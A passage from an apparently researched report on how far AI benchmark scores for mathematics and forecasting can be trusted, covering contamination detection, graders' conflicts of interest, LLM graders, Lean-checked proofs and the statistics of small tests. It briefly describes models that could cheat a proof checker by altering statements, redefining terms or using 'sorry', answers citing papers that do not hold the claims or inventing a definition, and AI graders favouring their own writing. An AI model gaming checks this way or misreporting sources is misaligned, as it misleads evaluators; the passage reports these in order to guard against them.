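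The organisers ran the entries on new files and on Mellum, a model the entrants had not been able to practise on. They measured AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen file from the training data higher than a randomly chosen file from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The competition had only two entries. The winner, SERSEM, scored 0.773 on one of the practice models and 0.753 on Mellum, while the other entry and three standard methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

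SERSEM gives less weight to routine code and more to comments, long names and a programmer's other individual choices. It examines the model's internal activity as well as its output. This requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial systems.

Even 0.773 is too low to settle whether a model has seen a given file. If the scores for seen and unseen files follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of the unseen files will catch only about 10% of the seen ones. If 1 file in 20 had been in the training data, about two-thirds of the flagged files would be false alarms. Katzy and colleagues point out that a lower cutoff catches more of the seen files but also wrongly flags more of the unseen ones. Averaging scores over a whole test would give a clearer signal, but only if the average were compared with that of similar files the model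 had certainly not seen.

AI-written text also causes false alarms. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that existing methods can rate it as more likely to have been in the training data than text that really was, because language models write by choosing probable words. This is a problem for the many tests whose questions a language model has written or reworded. *What Really is a Member?* shows that someone who controls the training data can alter it so that these methods do much worse than guessing. A developer could therefore make contaminated test material look unseen.

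The third approach, used in the GSM1k study, is to compare scores on the suspect test with scores on a new test built to match it. This works on commercial models because it requires only their answers, and unlike the other two methods it can reveal selection among variants. The luckiest of the 27 versions would score 64% on the original 50 questions, but only about 50% on average on new ones. However, the comparison misses any advantage that carries over to new questions, such as the gains from training on half of the MuSR stories.

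A twin can also mislead if it differs from the original in anything except newness. Researchers often check for contamination by testing whether a model does worse on questions about material from after its training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues made two sets of questions from the same material, one with a language model and the other by removing words from the original text. Scores on the two sets followed very different patterns around the cutoff. Whether scores drop may therefore depend on how researchers write the questions.

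## Who grades the answers, and what do they stand to gain?

Even if a question never leaks, the score depends on whoever marks the answer. Marking is simple when the answer is a number or a prediction of whether an event will happen. A proof can take an expert hours to read, and the people most willing to do that often have a stake in the result.

Four conflicts of interest are common. An AI developer may grade its own model. A company may own or pay for a test used to evaluate its model, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. The person who set a problem may judge rival solutions to it. And a company that sells training data or models may also publish rankings of its customers' models. Each conflict is a reason to look for an independent check, though none by itself makes a score wrong.

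### Developers marking their own models

Google DeepMind and OpenAI claimed the same score on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO's coordinators, the officials who mark the students' work, marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI recruited former IMO medallists to mark its own.

Both scores were 35 points, exactly the cutoff for a gold medal, so one point less would have meant silver. The medallists were well qualified, and OpenAI published the proofs for anyone to check. But graders have to judge whether to deduct a point for a small gap in a proof, and OpenAI had chosen the graders. A company that arranges its own marking can also choose not to publish a bad result.

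Later accounts often leave out this difference. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that both companies "had won gold", although the IMO had certified only Google's score.

It is less clear who graded the answers behind the perfect scores that RedNote and Huawei announced in July 2026. Under the rules, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, which makes leaked solutions less likely but doesn't show who did the grading.

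A developer can also misjudge what its model has achieved even when every proof is correct. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, did not know about. Finding them was useful, but asking Bloom first would have prevented the mistake.

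Academic teams have similar conflicts. Jiang and colleagues graded their own nine solutions to First Proof's October problems using a language model that compared only the final statements with the published answers and did not review the proofs. If a problem asks for a proof of a given statement, this comparison tests almost nothing, because the statement is already in the question.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) handled one conflict of interest better. It includes a solution to a problem that one of its own authors had submitted. Three outside experts reviewed the solution and judged the results new and the argument probably correct.

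Even when independent referees mark the answers, a developer can still choose how to present the marks. In June, First Proof's referees passed six of ProofCouncil's proofs and five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's. *ProofCouncil* compares the two systems only on the nine problems ProofCouncil answered, which makes the result six to four. Leaving out the other problem is defensible because of the server errors on it, but it widens ProofCouncil's lead from one proof to two.

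Readers can allow for such choices if they know who made them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey that discusses the June results, discloses that nine of its authors developed or supervised the UCLA harness.

### Companies that sell data and rank models

Scale AI sells AI developers training data written by experts, and it also ranks models on private questions in its SEAL leaderboards. Bansal and Maini point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that OpenAI and Cohere were customers of Scale AI while it was ranking their models. Keeping the questions private protects against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions happen to suit a customer's model.

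A company could favour its customers on purpose, but Bansal and Maini are more interested in how it might do so by accident. If the same experts write training answers and judge test answers, a model trained on their writing picks up their preferences, and the experts then prefer its answers.

To measure this effect, Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the experts of two rival companies. The two models had almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model (Model A) on GPT-4o's answers and another (Model B) on Claude's. Both copies answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better answer to each query.

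| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Bansal and Maini calculate each judge's bias from the number of times the two judges preferred the model trained on that judge's answers:

bias = (own judge's votes − other judge's votes) / (own judge's votes + other judge's votes)

For GPT-4o, this is (407 − 314) / (407 + 314), or 12.9%. For Claude, it is (489 − 396) / (489 + 396), or 10.5%. They also converted the votes into Elo ratings, the scale Chatbot Arena used. Model A was rated 1003 with GPT-4o as the judge and 959 with Claude. Developers have boasted publicly about leads much smaller than that 44-point difference.

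The disagreement between the judges is too large to be chance, but the experiment can't show that both were biased. Each judge had to pick one of the two models, so both calculations use the same difference of 93 votes. If Model B was better on 61% of the queries, Claude was fair and GPT-4o favored Model A, but if the two models were equally good, GPT-4o was fair and Claude favored Model B. Independent human verdicts on the same answers would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

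Language models may also have more consistent tastes than a group of human experts, which would exaggerate the effect. Bansal and Maini say that they do not see it in the actual SEAL rankings. (Maini was also affiliated with DatologyAI, a company that itself works on data curation.)

The main recommendation is to keep the people who help train models separate from the people who evaluate them. Another is for evaluators to disclose their financial ties publicly, similar to the disclosures common in finance. Disclosure is easy, but readers still have to guess how much the ties affected the ranking.

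### First Proof's referees

First Proof faces a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid in specialized research. Often only a few dozen people can judge a proof properly, and the problem's author is one of them and knows most of the others. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues asked the problem authors to suggest referees and recruited three for each problem. Each author also suggested the expert who checked the author's own proof before the test.

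A problem's author might want it to look hard for AI, or might be too generous to a proof that resembles their own. The organizers mainly guarded against this by hiding which system had written each proof. They gave the proofs random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system was which. This made it hard for referees to favour one company, but they knew that all the proofs came from AI. An author who was sceptical or enthusiastic about AI in general could still have marked every system too harshly or too kindly.

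The referees' most important decision was whether a proof needed minor revisions, which counted as a pass, or major revisions, which did not. When they were unsure about an error, they had to ask whether a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions.

Gilbert wrote in *First Proof, Second Proof*, a behind-the-scenes account, that proofs would "have to get citations correct", but the instructions did not let referees fail a correct proof for missing citations.

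This rule mattered for the Möbius band problem, where the UCLA harness followed Richard Schwartz's published proof without citing it. One referee pointed out that the harness had cited other papers, and called it "pretty shocking that mine is not". Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that readers can deduce who the referee was. It was almost certainly Schwartz, who had also set the problem.

Schwartz had an obvious interest in getting credit, but was also the person most likely to notice the borrowing. The proof still passed because its mathematics was correct. The rule here kept a fair complaint about credit from affecting that verdict.

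The published summaries describe the referees as split over the rating for only 2 of the 39 proofs. On ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 1, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions". On its proof for Problem 8, the referees debated between rejection and major revisions. Neither split affected whether the proof passed. The summaries describe the referees as unanimous on at least 21 proofs, and for most of the others they give only a combined opinion.

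That is impressive agreement for work this difficult, but the referees met in person for two days at Harvard and could ask each other mathematical questions. Although they had instructions to make their own judgements, a misunderstanding could have spread from one referee to another.

October's numerical scoring requires an average of at least 0.5 for correctness, so a proof with two referees can pass even if one gives it 1 and the other gives it 0. *From Solvers to Research* adds that a system could get 0 rather than a negative score by admitting that its solution was only partial. This rewards honesty and saves the referees from searching for hidden gaps.

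### Who pays First Proof

First Proof asks for donations from the companies whose systems it considers testing. By June, it had received money from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a grant from Google.org was pending. The donations are unrestricted, so the companies don't decide how First Proof spends them. It used them to create problems and assess solutions, which included giving each referee a modest amount of research funding. It did not use them to pay its editors or directors. For the October round, First Proof also had support from Google.org and DARPA, the US military's research agency.

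Referees were paid partly with money from a company whose model they were judging. This probably did not change the marks much, because the referees did not know which proofs came from that model. A donor could have more influence over what the organizers test or how long the project survives. Anthropic's harness solved only three problems in October, so donating does not guarantee a good result.

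The people who contributed problems promised not to work or consult for AI companies during the June round, but the June report mentions no similar promise from referees. The referees were anonymous, as Nature noted, so outsiders can't look up their ties to AI companies.

Outsiders can still check First Proof's marking, because the project published the problems, the human and AI proofs, every referee report and the reasons for each verdict. Any mathematician in the field who thinks a verdict is wrong can point to the line in question. The public could read the proofs behind OpenAI's IMO score but had no comparable set of referee reports.

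### AI models as graders

First Proof's approach takes a lot of experts' time. Abouzaid said that one of the main findings of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Language models would be far cheaper graders and can quickly grade thousands of proofs.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 145 problems from six mathematics contests and had three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) write a proof for each, 435 in all. Five people with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam scored the proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one of them marked the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

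The researchers then had six language models mark the same proofs. Given only the problem and basic instructions, all six gave scores that were too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. These errors are large because the proofs were mostly poor. Even on the Putnam, the contest where the proofs scored highest, the experts' average score was only 3.1.

Giving the grader a marking scheme for each problem, which listed the steps that earned points and the faults that lost them, helped a lot. With both a scheme and a reference solution, o3's average bias fell from 0.92 points to almost zero, and its scores were within one point of the experts' on 76.5% of proofs. Ma and colleagues got the best results by also running the grader several times and combining the scores, which reduced the average error to 0.93 points.

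The grader's error of about one point is small enough for some purposes, such as choosing the best of 16 proofs for each problem. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for those experts chose. The same error is more of a concern in a contest like the 2025 IMO, where one point separated gold from silver.

Writing a marking scheme also requires a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from existing solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. A scheme based on one proof can be a poor guide to grading a proof that takes a different route, such as ProofCouncil's solution to the noisy string problem. An unsolved problem has no solution to base a scheme on, so the grader has to work without one, and all six models were too generous under those conditions.

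More recent models can be generous judges too. *QEDBench* (2026) tested AI judges on university-level proofs and found that four of them gave scores up to 0.18, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36 higher than human experts did, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts gave GPT-5 Pro an average of 0.72 in discrete mathematics and Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 0.63. The choice of judge can therefore affect a score more than the choice of model. The ranking will still be right if the same judge marks every model and is equally generous to all.

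A model's grades will be wrong if it favours its own work. Bansal and Maini cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models recognize and favour their own writing. The effect may be weaker for proofs than for general questions, because a proof is either correct or not. But a model that made a mistake while writing a proof may well miss the same mistake while marking it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, three of the six graders had each written a third of the proofs, and an average error over all the proofs can't show whether they marked their own more leniently.

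The safest approach is to check AI graders against people on the same test. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) comes with data that make this possible. For each submission to a mathematics challenge, the data include the human verdict and the verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with and without special grading software.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof written in Lean needs no human or AI grader, because Lean's software checks every step. Researchers can therefore test models on unsolved problems, which have no known answers to compare against. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the test of 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, works this way. Each problem is a precise statement in Lean that a model has to prove or disprove.

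Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. When it submits a proof, a program called Comparator checks the proof in an isolated environment the model cannot reach.

Comparator guards against several ways of cheating. A model could prove a slightly different statement or redefine a term to make the problem trivial, so Comparator requires the statement and all its definitions to match the originals exactly. Lean also accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Comparator rejects any proof that relies on this. Finally, it runs the whole proof again through Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks whether each step is valid.

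At launch in September 2026, the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%. The other four models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic, scored zero. GPT-6 Astra also solved a third problem in the same run, at a cost of $405, but Epoch AI left that solution out of the score because it had accidentally given the model too large a budget. The model's prices had not been announced, so Epoch AI had measured its spending at a cheaper model's prices.

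That third problem was one Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", and it dates from 1931. Take a set of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1), have this property. Erdős conjectured that no such set can be much more tightly packed, so that its largest number N always satisfies

N ≥ c · 2^n

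for some fixed c > 0. GPT-6 Astra proved that there is no such c. However small a fraction of 2^n someone asks for, there is a set whose largest number is below it.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and brought its total to five problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. The further attempts can't be used to compare companies, because no other model got the same extra chances.

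It hardly matters who checks a proof with Lean, because anyone who doubts a published proof can run the check themselves. Epoch AI's financial history with OpenAI is therefore less of a concern here, and disputes about generous markers or missing marking schemes do not arise.

People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original question. Of the 68 statements, 50 come from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Small differences in wording can change the answer. In earlier work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. The agent proved the statement for one meaning and disproved it for another, and a third version is still open.

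Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is new. The published solutions behind Weil's October 2025 announcement could have passed if somebody had translated them into Lean. Bloom avoided that mistake in *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing problems he believed to be open and fixing the list in advance. An expert still has to read a proof to judge how original it is. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in six separate attempts, and after a first look, Bloom and Epoch AI thought the six proofs contained three different arguments.

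The check is also stricter than First Proof's referees. It gives no credit for a partial solution, or for a correct proof that the model fails to translate into Lean. That translation can be enormous. Burnham cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a known theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A low score may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability, especially when the budget is only $300.

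A test of open problems also shrinks as people and AI systems solve them. By October 29, 2026, they had solved 17 of the 68, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*. OpenAI solved many of these in a single release of more than 700 proofs that month. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had training data from after June, so they could not have learned the solutions. For a model trained on later material, Epoch AI would have to leave out the problems solved before that model's cutoff, which could leave only 51.

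## How much can a small test show?

Even a test with no leaks and impartial graders can be too small to show much. In First Proof's October round, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Two equally good systems could easily differ by that much by chance.

### Why clean problems are scarce

First Proof needs problems that mathematicians have recently solved, with short proofs that they have not yet published. In February, Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few such problems a year. They did not call their first ten problems a benchmark, partly because ten were too few and partly because they had no formal grading scheme. By June they had a grading scheme and called the test a benchmark, though it still had only ten problems.

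Grading also limits the size of the test. First Proof recruited 30 specialists to referee the ten June problems, so at that rate a 60-problem test would need 180. Forecasting questions take much less work, since software can write hundreds of them from public data, but many of those questions depend on the same events.

### How precise is a score out of ten?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a huge imaginary collection of similar questions. A system's true rate is the share of the whole collection that it would solve. Its score on the test will usually be a little above or below that, and the standard error measures how far off it is likely to be:

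standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If researchers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true rate.

The normal approximation for a 95% confidence interval works well for thousands of questions but badly for ten. For a score of nine out of ten, the interval runs from 71% to 109%, although no score can exceed 100%. For ten out of ten, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

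Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using systems whose true rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval for questions that are simply right or wrong:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

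For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The extra terms pull the middle of the interval towards 50% and keep both ends between 0 and 100%. They matter less as n grows. For nine out of ten, the formula gives

(1.092 ± 0.267) / 1.384

or about 60% to 98%. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, First Proof, October | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
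| GPT-6 Astra, First Proof, October | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, First Proof, June | 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| Humanize, First Proof, October | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 2 of 68 | 1% to 10% |

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about how likely each true rate was before the test. If every rate was equally likely, a score of nine out of ten gives an interval of 59% to 98%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. This approach can also estimate the probability that one system is better than another. Treating the two October scores as separate tests gives a probability of about 84% that ProofCouncil's true rate is higher than GPT-6 Astra's, which favors ProofCouncil but leaves a lot of doubt.

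Reported error bars are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found typical testing software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. If a standard error is half what it should be, an interval reported as 95% contains the true rate only about two-thirds of the time.

Even a correct interval accounts only for chance. First Proof's organizers balanced the problems by field, place and apparent difficulty and limited the length of the proofs, so the problems were not a random sample of research mathematics. The interval also doesn't account for accidents. In June, server errors on one problem may have lowered ProofCouncil's score by ten percentage points.

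### Comparing two systems on the same problems

Miller recommends comparing two systems question by question when they take the same test. A hard question lowers both scores, so taking the difference cancels out much of the luck in the choice of questions.

For a small test with right or wrong answers, there is an exact way to do this. Problems that both systems solved, or both failed, say nothing about which is better, so the test ignores them. If the systems are equally good, each remaining problem is like a coin toss. Suppose one system solves two problems that the other misses, and the other has no such successes. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, between equally good systems:

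p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5

Two equally good systems that disagree on two problems will split them 2–0 half the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. A 5–0 split is not quite significant (p = 0.0625), but a 6–0 split is (p = 0.031). On a ten-problem test, a system has to solve at least six more problems than its rival for the difference to be significant.

| Comparison in First Proof | Solved only by the first | Solved only by the second | p-value |
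|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, June | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra, October | 3 | 1 | 0.625 |
| ProofCouncil and Momus, June | 5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Humanize, October | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| ProofCouncil and Humanize, October | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |

The June rows leave out Problem 6, which ProofCouncil never answered. Combining ProofCouncil's two comparisons with OpenAI's models gives a 5–1 split and a p-value of 0.22, which is weak evidence that its harness helps. If Problem 6 counts as a failure, the split is 5–2 and the p-value rises to 0.45.

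Comparing many pairs also makes a false alarm more likely. October's five systems form ten pairs, and a simple, cautious correction is to multiply each p-value by ten. ProofCouncil's lead over Humanize remains statistically significant after this correction (p = 0.039), but GPT-6 Astra's does not.

More questions do not help if both systems fail them. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and no other model solved any. The other 66 problems do not affect a comparison between Astra and another model, so the p-value is again 0.5.

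Small tests are also a poor way to find out which part of a system matters. Jiang and colleagues ran their Ansatz harness on the June problems and counted ten passes, including one for a partial solution. They then removed or replaced one component at a time, such as the separate checker or the advice on strategy, and the four altered versions passed eight, seven, six and six. Even the largest gap, with four problems passed only by the full version and none passed only by the altered one, has a p-value of 0.125. The full version also had twice as many workers (the copies of the model that write proofs) and extra time on two problems. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot isolate each component's effect.

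### How many problems would be enough?

Miller gives a formula for planning a test. In its simplest form, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and V is the variance of the difference between the two systems' results on a question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

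Suppose one system's true rate is 90%, another's is 70%, and each takes a separate test. V is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.30, and d is 0.2. The formula gives 59, so each system needs about 60 problems. If a mathematician can supply three problems a year, the 120 problems for both tests would take 40 mathematicians a year to supply.

A small test can show more if both systems attempt the same problems. If the better system solves everything the weaker one does, about 40 shared problems are enough to detect the difference with the exact test. With ten, the same real difference would be statistically significant less than 1% of the time.

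Letting each system attempt every problem several times also reduces noise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, increasing the attempts from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, a ten-question test would go from roughly 59 points to 34. First Proof's referees would have to read ten times as many proofs to get that improvement, and the test would still be too small to reliably distinguish a score of 90% from one of 70%.

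Forecasting tests can have many more questions, but the differences between good forecasters are small. Suppose one forecaster's average Brier score is 0.01 better than another's, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.2. Near the top of ForecastBench, 0.01 is worth about 1.6 points on its index. For an observed gap of that size to be significant, the number of independent questions has to be about

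n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,540

Even that many questions will often be too few. If the true difference is exactly 0.01, the observed difference will fall below 0.01 by chance about half the time, and the test will miss it. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,140 questions. If the two forecasters usually agree, the standard deviation is smaller and the test needs far fewer questions. Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 cuts both numbers of questions to a quarter.

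### Related questions count for less

Those numbers assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same election are not, because a forecaster who is wrong about the winner will probably get many of them wrong. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 1,540 forecasting questions provide as much information as 550 independent ones.

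In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how the number of templates affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a school arithmetic test that makes many versions of each problem by changing the details. When a model answered 100 problems from 100 different templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems were ten versions each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

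A test loses less precision when questions from the same source have less in common. In SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, 40 tasks from two projects give about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage, Miller found the correct standard error was about three times the usual one.

The standard correction estimates the correlation from the test itself, so it needs a reasonable number of groups. If all 40 software tasks come from one project, the results can't show how much scores vary between projects. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from the public results of ten earlier systems. For tests covering at least two projects, that estimate predicted the extra noise for a typical new system to within 3%, although individual systems varied a lot.

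### Are the new problems easier?

Tests that publish their problems need new ones every time, so a higher score may mean only that the new problems are easier. From June to October, ProofCouncil's score on First Proof rose from six to nine, and the score of OpenAI's entry rose from five to seven. Even if both sets of problems were equally hard and neither system had improved, luck would produce a gap as large as ProofCouncil's about 30% of the time and as large as OpenAI's about 65% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test for two separate samples. The two rises are not independent evidence, because ProofCouncil relies mainly on OpenAI's models. The longer proofs and lower costs in October are better evidence of progress than the scores.

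Organizers can run an old model on the new problems to check whether scores rose because the problems were easier or because the systems were better. Suppose First Proof had run ChatGPT 5.5 Pro again in October. If it had solved about five problems, as in June, the two sets would probably be about equally hard. If it had solved seven, GPT-6 Astra's apparent gain would have disappeared. Either way, the old and new models would have faced the same problems, so the organizers could have used the exact paired test.

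None of the five systems First Proof tested in October was an unchanged entry from June. Rerunning a June system would have cost little in computing, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's June run cost $117, but experts would have had to grade ten more proofs. A rerun also requires that the old model still be available unchanged and that the run finish before the solutions come out. Even then, with only ten problems, solving two more would not be a statistically significant gain.

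Running a new system on old problems is less reliable. Jiang and colleagues tested Ansatz on the June problems in September, three months after First Proof had published the solutions. They turned off web access, but the underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, may already have learned the solutions in training. They also judged the results themselves, so their ten passes are not comparable with the six that First Proof's referees gave ProofCouncil.

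### What screening does to the scores

Dropping problems that current models can solve keeps a small test useful, but it lowers the scores of the models used for screening more than it lowers other models' scores.

Suppose two equally good models, X and Y, each solve 50 of 100 candidate problems. Both solve 35, each solves another 15 that the other misses, and neither solves the remaining 35. If the organizers screen with X, they remove the 50 problems it solved. Y solves 15 of the 50 that are left, or 30%, while X solves none unless it does better on a second attempt, so two equally good models can appear 30 points apart.

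In April, Abouzaid and colleagues screened the problems with models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind Momus. They also used GPT-5.5, but not the related ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model behind the other three June entries. This put Momus at a disadvantage, but probably a modest one, because the organizers dropped only two problems. Even if Momus would have solved both and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro neither, Momus would have had three passes instead of one, still fewer than ChatGPT's five. The technical faults in Momus's run may have mattered more.

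A single attempt is also a noisy measure of what a model can't solve. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians compiled that spring. Five leading models made one attempt each, and 41 questions remained unsolved. Three of the same models then made 20 attempts each, which left 16 unsolved. Repeated attempts therefore solved at least 25 questions that the same models had failed the first time. Two models that reason for longer then made three attempts each, which left two questions unsolved.

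A model can therefore seem to improve on a screened test without changing. It starts with a score of zero because the screening removed every problem it solved, and it will probably solve a few of the remaining ones on another attempt. To measure progress, organizers should compare a new model with a fresh run of the old one, not with the old one's screening results.

Because the problems were screened, the best June system's score of six out of ten probably understates the share of similar unscreened problems it could have solved.

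### What small tests show well

A single success can show that something is possible. ProofCouncil's proof for the noisy string problem showed that an AI system could prove an unpublished result in a new way, and it would have shown this even if the system had failed the other nine problems. Likewise, GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 problems on *FrontierMath Erdős*, but those solutions show that a model can solve open problems of real mathematical interest without human help.

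Showing that a model can solve a problem doesn't show that it can do so reliably. AI companies often announce the problems their models solve without disclosing how many they tried, which *FrontierMath Erdős* calls "a numerator without a denominator". Even a small test supplies the denominator if the organizers choose the problems in advance and report every failure.

A test of ten problems can also reveal a very large gap, such as the one between ProofCouncil and Humanize, but it cannot measure the gap precisely or show whether the harness or the underlying model caused it.

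Small tests are especially good for studying how systems fail, because experts have time to read every answer. The June referees found missing or incorrect references in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers. The Wilson interval for eight out of ten starts at 49%, so the fault was clearly common on problems like these. On Problem 3, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness built on it failed in much the same way. Each attributed two key claims to papers that do not appear to contain them, and one of the UCLA harness's claims was false.

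The referees' comments also show differences between failures that count the same in the score. ProofCouncil had the right approach to Problem 10, and one referee thought an expert could repair the proof in two days to a week. Momus failed the same problem because it made up a definition of the central concept. A rare fault is much harder to catch. If it appears in none of a system's ten answers, it could still affect up to 28% of answers to similar problems, based on the Wilson interval.

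## Can anyone check a result from a secret or used-up test?

A score of nine out of ten could partly reflect luck, but readers can at least see how First Proof's referees reached their verdicts. With many other tests, outsiders have to take the score on trust. They may want to check that the tester calculated it correctly, that the questions and official answers are sound, and that a new test of the same kind would give a similar result. Publishing everything makes the calculation and the answers easy to check but also uses up the test.

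| What a reader may want to check | Everything published, test used up | Questions kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| The tester calculated the score correctly | Anyone can regrade the models' answers | Only the owner and people it lets in can do this |
| The questions and answers are sound | Any expert can look for mistakes | Only the owner and people it lets in can do this |
| A new test gives a similar result | Anyone can write similar questions, but newer models may have learned from the old ones | The owner can write more questions, and outsiders can imitate them only if they know the method |

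A common compromise is to publish the method and keep the questions private. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) do this in *K-Bench*, which tests how chatbots handle conversations about suicide, self-harm and other risks. They publish their methods and overall results, but not the transcripts or the prompts behind the simulated patients. They point out that two similar tests are open, so others can repeat them but developers can also train on the scenarios. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) made the same choice in *M-GATE*, which covers 30 languages, and released only sample questions. Other researchers can use a published method to write a similar test, but they can't use it to find a wrong answer in the original.

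### Was the score calculated correctly?

The same model can get different scores on the same questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI study in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, depending on the settings. One setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Popular testing programs set it to 0, 0.5 or 1 by default.

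Publishing the questions is therefore not enough if the tester leaves out the settings. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) rated twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight papers on tests for AI agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older kinds of test averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi did all the rating alone, so another rater might give somewhat different scores.

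Good records can make a secret test easier to interpret. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025, the model solved 1 of 48 problems, or 2%. Connection errors affected 8 of the 48 attempts, and Epoch AI generally marked these as wrong. Without the errors, the score could in theory have been as high as 19%, though it would probably have stayed close to 2% because Grok did so badly on the rest. Readers can judge this only because Epoch AI published the number of errors.

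### FrontierMath's error audit

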